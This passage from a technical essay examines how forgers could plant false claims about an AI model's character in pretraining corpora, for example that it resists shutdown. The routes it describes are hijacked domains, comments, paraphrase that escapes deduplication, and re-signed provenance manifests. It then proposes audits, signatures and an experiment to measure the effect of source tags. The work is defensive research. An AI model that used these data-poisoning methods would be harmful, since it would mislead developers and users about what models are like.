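A rewritten page also has no crawl record, because the crawler never downloaded those words. Giving it the source's plain tag would attribute the rewriting model's mistakes to the developer. If the developer wrote that the model accepted shutdown in all 200 tests, a paraphrase might say it always accepts shutdown. About a third of the planted claims disappeared in Graf and colleagues' test, and official statements may well lose details at a similar rate.

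Leaving out the tag would be worse, because the model could no longer connect a forged claim with forger.example. A single tag for all rewritten text would have the same problem, because it would group the developer's statements with the forger's.

The best option is a tag that names both the source and the rewriting, such as "northlab.example, rewritten by a model". The pipeline should also store the identifier of the original crawl record so that an auditor can compare the two versions. If the source had a third-party tag, the rewrite should keep it. WRAP makes this fairly easy because it handles each paragraph separately, so the pipeline can rewrite and label the comments apart from the post before rejoining the page. However, no published experiment has tested such tags, and a model might not learn to treat them differently from plain source tags.

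Rewriting also hides copies from deduplication. A thorough paraphrase shares few 5-grams with its source, so MinHash will usually treat it as a new document. This is true whether a scraper paraphrases the developer's statement or a forger paraphrases one false claim a hundred times.

Methods that compare meaning could catch some of these. DataComp-LM tested one on about 100 million documents, using a separate model to group them by topic and wording and then removing very similar ones. The language model trained on the remaining documents performed worse, and the method took too much computation to use on the whole corpus. It might also not suit provenance, because a statement that the model accepts shutdown and a statement that it resists shutdown cover the same subject in nearly the same words.

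## Measuring and improving the reliability of a tag

Takeovers, comments, stray copies and rewriting can all put a forger's words under northlab.example. To find out how often this has happened in a corpus, a developer has to compare tagged documents with a separate record of who wrote them. This comparison measures tag precision, the share of tagged documents that the named party wrote.

### How to audit a tag

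The auditor should first write down the claim the tag must support. For the shutdown statement, the claim should be that the developer's staff wrote or approved the text. If many pages have comments, the auditor should judge passages instead of whole pages.

The auditor should sample from the finished corpus, because deduplication and rewriting can leave a tag on text it wasn't assigned to. One sample should be random, and a second should cover the topic a forger would choose, which here is the model's character, including its attitude to shutdown. The auditor can find documents on that topic with several search phrases and a classifier, since a single keyword would miss paraphrases. If there are only a few hundred, the auditor can read them all.

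Evidence of authorship must be independent of the tag and the page, because a forger can copy the letterhead and style, and the audit is testing the address itself. The developer's publishing logs are better evidence, because they record which account added a text and when. For a closed institute, the auditor may have to rely on former staff, printed reports, or copies archived before the domain lapsed. Some documents will remain unresolved, so the auditor should calculate precision twice, once counting them as genuine and once as forged.

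Staff who review the sample may approve anything that looks right. To measure this, the auditor can mix in some known fakes. If staff accept every genuine document, a share $\varphi$ of the fakes and a share $p_{\text{obs}}$ of the real sample, the corrected precision is

$$p=\frac{p_{\text{obs}}-\varphi}{1-\varphi}.$$

For example, if they accept 15.2% of the sample and 5% of the fakes, the precision is about 10.7%.

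If a random sample of $n$ documents contains no forgeries, the true share of forgeries could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. For example, a site with 20,000 pages could have 200 forged pages even if a random sample of 300 contains none.

Precision also doesn't account for genuine statements that lost their tag, for instance when deduplication kept a scraper's copy instead of the original. The auditor can find these by searching the corpus for each statement on the developer's own list and recording which tag it carries.

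An audit covers only text already in the corpus. To estimate what a future forger could get into it, a developer could run HALFLIFE, the comment experiment from *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, on saved copies of northlab.example. This would give a survival rate for that site instead of the web-wide average.

### High precision overall, low precision on one topic

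Suppose a host has 20,000 genuine pages and 250 forged ones, the number of documents that was enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Its precision is

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}250}\approx98.8\%.$$

But suppose all 250 forgeries are about the model's character, which only 30 genuine pages discuss. On that topic, precision is

$$\frac{30}{30+250}\approx10.7\%.$$

These numbers are hypothetical, but a forger has strong reason to concentrate on one subject. A random sample of 300 pages would include about four on this topic, too few to measure the tag's precision on it.

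Adding genuine pages is a slow way to fix this. With all 250 forgeries still there, the developer would need 4,750 genuine pages on the topic to reach 95% precision. With only the original 30 genuine pages, an audit would have to remove at least 249 of the forgeries to reach the same precision.

Bayes' rule shows how much a tagged claim should move a reader. Suppose the reader opens one page on this topic, tagged northlab.example, and it claims that the model resisted shutdown. Let $q$ be the tag's precision on the topic. A genuine page makes the claim with probability $a$ if it is true and $b$ if it is false. A forged page makes it with probability $f$ either way, because the forger doesn't care whether it is true. The reader should multiply the odds that the claim is true by

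$$L=\frac{qa+(1-q)f}{qb+(1-q)f}.$$

Take $a=0.9$, $b=0.05$ and $f=1$, and a reader who starts out 10% confident in the claim:

| Precision the reader assumes | $L$ | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 67% |
| 98.8% (whole host) | 14.6 | 62% |
| 10.7% (this topic) | 1.10 | 11% |

A reader who relies on the host's overall precision will be far too confident. With the right figure, the reader should hardly change their mind because of the page.

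Reading more of the forged pages makes the error worse if the reader treats each one as separate evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.10 for each of 250 pages would raise them by a factor of more than 20 billion. But one forger wrote all the pages, so the 249 after the first add almost no evidence. A language model has no built-in way to correct for this, because it trains on each page in turn.

### Which improvement stops which attack

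| Measure | Stops | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text in several crawls | Brief hijacks, comments that moderators remove | Long takeovers | New statements wait for months |
| Domain-ownership history | Re-registered domains | Abandoned subdomains, break-ins, comments | Dated records for every trusted domain |
| Staff-only paths | Comments, forum posts, user uploads | Takeovers and break-ins that reach those paths | Upkeep of the list |
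| Content hashes | Changes after the first capture | Forgeries already there at the first capture | Harmless edits fail the check |
| Publisher signatures | Takeovers and break-ins by anyone without the key | Stolen keys and insiders | The publisher must sign every statement |

The best choice depends on how the forgeries got in. Suppose that of the 250 forged pages, 150 are forum posts, 80 are on an abandoned subdomain, and 20 came from a break-in to the folder where staff publish. Checking domain-ownership history would remove none of them, because the developer never lost the domain. Limiting the trusted tag to the staff folder would remove 230 and raise the topic's precision from 10.7% to 60%. Requiring signatures would remove all 250, if the developer had signed all 30 genuine pages and kept the signing key off the server.

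An ownership check would help much more with the lapsed project site, northlab-evals.example, because it would exclude everything fetched after the forger re-registered the domain. The path list and the ownership check are probably the best places to start, since both can be limited to a short list of official sites.

Requiring text to appear in more than one crawl forces a forger to control the page for longer. A rule that accepts text only if it appears in two crawls at least 65 days apart would have excluded about two-thirds of the hijacks that Frieß and colleagues tracked. But most of those hijackers were spammers, and a forger who knew the rule could be less conspicuous and wait. The rule would also exclude a genuine statement that the developer published a week before the final crawl.

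Hashes protect users only if the download software checks them. Before Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of the ten image datasets they studied, only PubFig and FaceScrub came with hashes. Of the six most popular download scripts for each of these two datasets, only one could verify the hashes, and the PubFig one did so only if the user ran a separate script.

### Signed web pages

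A publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signed text hasn't changed. A forger who re-registers northlab-evals.example gets the address but not the developer's old key.

The web has several signing schemes, but none yet proves to a training pipeline who wrote an article. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* lets software sign chosen parts of a web request or response with a key separate from the site's certificate. A crawler could store this signature with the server's other headers and check it later.

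Much of the recent work authenticates crawlers rather than the pages they collect. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how a crawler can sign its requests. This helps websites tell a real crawler from an impostor, but gives the crawler no evidence about a page's author. As of 1 September 2026, the document was a working-group draft and not yet a standard.

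*Signature-based Integrity*, an early web proposal from WICG, protects files that a site loads, such as scripts, from an attacker who can alter them but can't get the signing key. The developer wants the same protection for its statements, but a text pipeline would need its own list of keys and its own checks.

Signed exchanges come closer because they put a page's address and content under one signature, so another site can pass the page on with proof of where it came from. This could solve the problem of genuine copies that lose the developer's name. But Yasskin's specification defines the publisher as whoever controls the server and can get a certificate for it. The forger who re-registered the project's domain would meet that definition and could sign the false report. WICG's *Signed HTTP Exchanges Implementation Checkpoints* (2024), a draft version that was due to expire in January 2025,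 states that the specification "deals with publishers rather than authors".

The pipeline should get the developer's public key once, through a channel other than the site, and reject signatures made with any other key. If it accepts whatever key the site currently serves, a new owner of the site can replace the key with their own.

### C2PA credentials for text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group with a standard for signing media files. The standard uses a Content Credential, or manifest, which is a signed set of statements about a file's origin and edits. The standard began mainly with images and video, but version 2.3 of the technical specification, dated December 2025 in its version history, added support for unstructured text (C2PA, 2026). In a February announcement, C2PA (2026) claimed more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications.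 That number covers all kinds of media, so it doesn't show how many publishers sign text.

Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lists three ways to attach a manifest under version 2.4:

| Method | Where the manifest goes | Likely problem in a training pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Unstructured text | Invisible characters at the end | Cleaning may remove them, or they may use up tokens |
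| Structured text | A block in a comment or at the top of the file, holding the manifest or a link | Code filters may remove it |
| HTML | An element in the page's hidden header, holding the manifest or a link | Text extraction drops it |

The first method uses a set of 256 invisible characters, one for each possible value of a byte. A 5,000-byte manifest therefore adds about 5,000 characters, which a tokenizer still has to process. Encypher, which sells signing services, says these characters remain when text is copied and pasted.

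Extraction would also break the signature even if the manifest survived, because it changes the file that the hash covers. The pipeline should therefore check the credential before extraction and include the result in the source tag. A page that the crawler cut off at its size limit would probably fail this check too.

A valid credential doesn't necessarily name the developer. Since version 2.0, C2PA's default list of trusted certificates has covered hardware and software, not people or organizations. A forger who uses approved writing software might therefore get a valid credential for a false statement. A developer could instead give its pipeline a separate trust list containing the developer's own certificate, and ignore the default list for this purpose.

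A credential also does not establish that its statements are true, as C2PA (2025) itself notes. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that a valid signature ties the metadata to a key and shows that nobody has altered it since. It also describes re-signing attacks, in which someone strips a manifest and attaches another with different statements. A pipeline that checks whether the signature is valid, but not who signed, would accept the replacement.

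*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports more basic faults in versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard. The standard doesn't require software to check whether an issuer has revoked a certificate, and an attacker can replace a timestamp without detection. In one case, a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the certificate in November 2025, but afterwards Adobe's checking tool still reported the signature as valid, while another approved tool reported it as invalid. Neither tool mentioned the revocation.

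Their examples are images, but revocation and timestamps matter just as much for text. If somebody steals the developer's signing key, a pipeline has to identify which statements the developer signed before the theft. The crawler's fetch time helps, because a page it stored in March can't have a signature from June.

Credentials can also expire. Golaszewski and colleagues describe an image from Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. A pipeline that checks pages when it crawls them and stores the result would avoid most of this problem.

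Missing credentials are harder to interpret. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that they are optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove them. So an unsigned page might be a forgery or an ordinary page. The developer can reduce this ambiguity for its own site by announcing that it signs every statement from a certain date, which makes an unsigned "official" page after that date suspicious.

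### Delivering statements directly

A developer that trains its own model doesn't need to get its statements from the web at all. It can put them straight into the training data under a tag that no crawled page ever receives:

1. Staff approve the exact text of each statement.
2. They store its hash in a signed list, separate from the web corpus.
3. The pipeline gives the special tag only to text whose hash is on the list.
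4. Before training, an engineer confirms that every document with the tag is on the list.

Reserved tokens around the tag would keep a page's author from producing the same input. No one could then obtain the tag through a comment, a hijacked domain or a hacked web server. The audit would also be much simpler, since the engineer could check every document instead of a sample.

However, the forged pages remain in the crawl, and the model can still learn from them. The special tag helps only if the model gives it more weight, and a few dozen documents may not be enough for the model to learn to do so. The developer should therefore also use the tag for many statements that other text can confirm, such as release dates and prices, because in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiments, models gave a tag more weight only when the tagged statements agreed with other data. Direct delivery also doesn't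 help other companies' models unless those companies agree to accept signed statements from the developer.

An insider with access to both the list and the signing key could add a false statement. Someone who can alter the stored training data after the final check could change the text under the tag. Requiring two people to approve each entry and checking the hashes again as the data enters training would make both attacks harder.

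Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their own defences, which assume that a dataset's maintainers and distributors are honest and that nobody has compromised its index. They suggest public logs like those for website certificates, which would expose a maintainer who gave different data to different users. A developer could publish the hashes of its direct statements in such a log, and ideally the statements themselves. Outsiders could then see what the developer says it told the model, but they couldn't confirm from the log that training used the same data.

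The developer's honesty matters most of all. With perfect precision, $q=1$ and the earlier formula reduces to

$$L=\frac{a}{b}.$$

If the developer would publish the claim that the model accepts shutdown whether or not it is true, then $a=b$ and $L=1$. The claim should then not change a reader's confidence at all, even though it certainly comes from the developer. A secure tag may even do harm here by making the model more likely to repeat the developer's publicity.

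### An experiment on the whole chain

Testing whether source tags protect against forgery requires one experiment that combines false pages, a real pipeline, pretraining and post-training. The simplest design uses three groups of models that differ only in their tags. One group has no tags, one has plain-text tags such as "URL: northlab.example", and one has tags between reserved tokens.

As in the smaller test of tagged claims, the claims should concern invented companies and their models. The experimenter assigns each claim at random to one of four conditions:

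| Condition | Tag from the pipeline | Page text |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | A site with a good record | The false claim |
| Untrusted | A site with a poor record | The false claim |
| Imitated | A site with a poor record | A typed copy of the trusted tag, then the false claim |
| Absent | None | The claim never appears |

The pages should go into saved crawl records and then through extraction, filtering and deduplication, so the experiment also measures how many survive. A second version should put equal numbers of pages from each condition directly into the training data, to separate the effect of a tag from the effect of survival.

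Every model then gets the same cooldown and the same post-training. Finally, the experimenter asks about each claim without a tag and records belief $B$, the share of claims that the model treats as true. Write $+$, $-$ and $i$ for the trusted, untrusted and imitated conditions. The effect of real tags is

$$\bigl[B_{\text{tags}}(+)-B_{\text{tags}}(-)\bigr]-\bigl[B_{\text{none}}(+)-B_{\text{none}}(-)\bigr].$$

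In the equal-numbers version, the second bracket should be close to zero, because models without tags can't tell the two conditions apart. A large value would point to a mistake in the setup. If real tags do have an effect, the forger's share of it is

$$\frac{B_{\text{tags}}(i)-B_{\text{tags}}(-)}{B_{\text{tags}}(+)-B_{\text{tags}}(-)}.$$

A result near 0 means that typing a tag gains the forger nothing, and a result near 1 means that the typed tag works as well as the real one. Comparing this number for plain-text tags and reserved tokens would show whether reserved tokens are worth the extra work.

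The experiment needs many claims because the effect may be small. With 100 claims in each condition and belief near 50%, the margin of error on a difference between two conditions is about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 claims in each condition, it is about 4 points. If each of those claims appears in 1,000 documents of 150 tokens, the three conditions with text add 450 million tokens, or 0.3% of a 160-billion-token run like Gao and colleagues'. Researchers should use a pilot to adjust the number of documents until the model believes about half of the claims, so that a tag has room to raise or lower belief.

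Four runs per group would let every claim appear once in each condition, for a total of twelve pretraining runs. At one or two billion parameters, this is expensive for a university but manageable for a large developer. The experimenter should also measure belief before post-training, because if post-training weakens belief in every claim, the gap between tags could disappear even though the tags had worked during pretraining.

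No published study appears to have run this whole experiment, though one may exist. Graf and colleagues trained without source tags. Krasheninnikov and colleagues used tags only when further training a finished model, and never forged a tag. Their format also worked when a definition read "According to many texts, xyz refers to Cleopatra", which is slightly more like ordinary prose but still very different from a forged web page.
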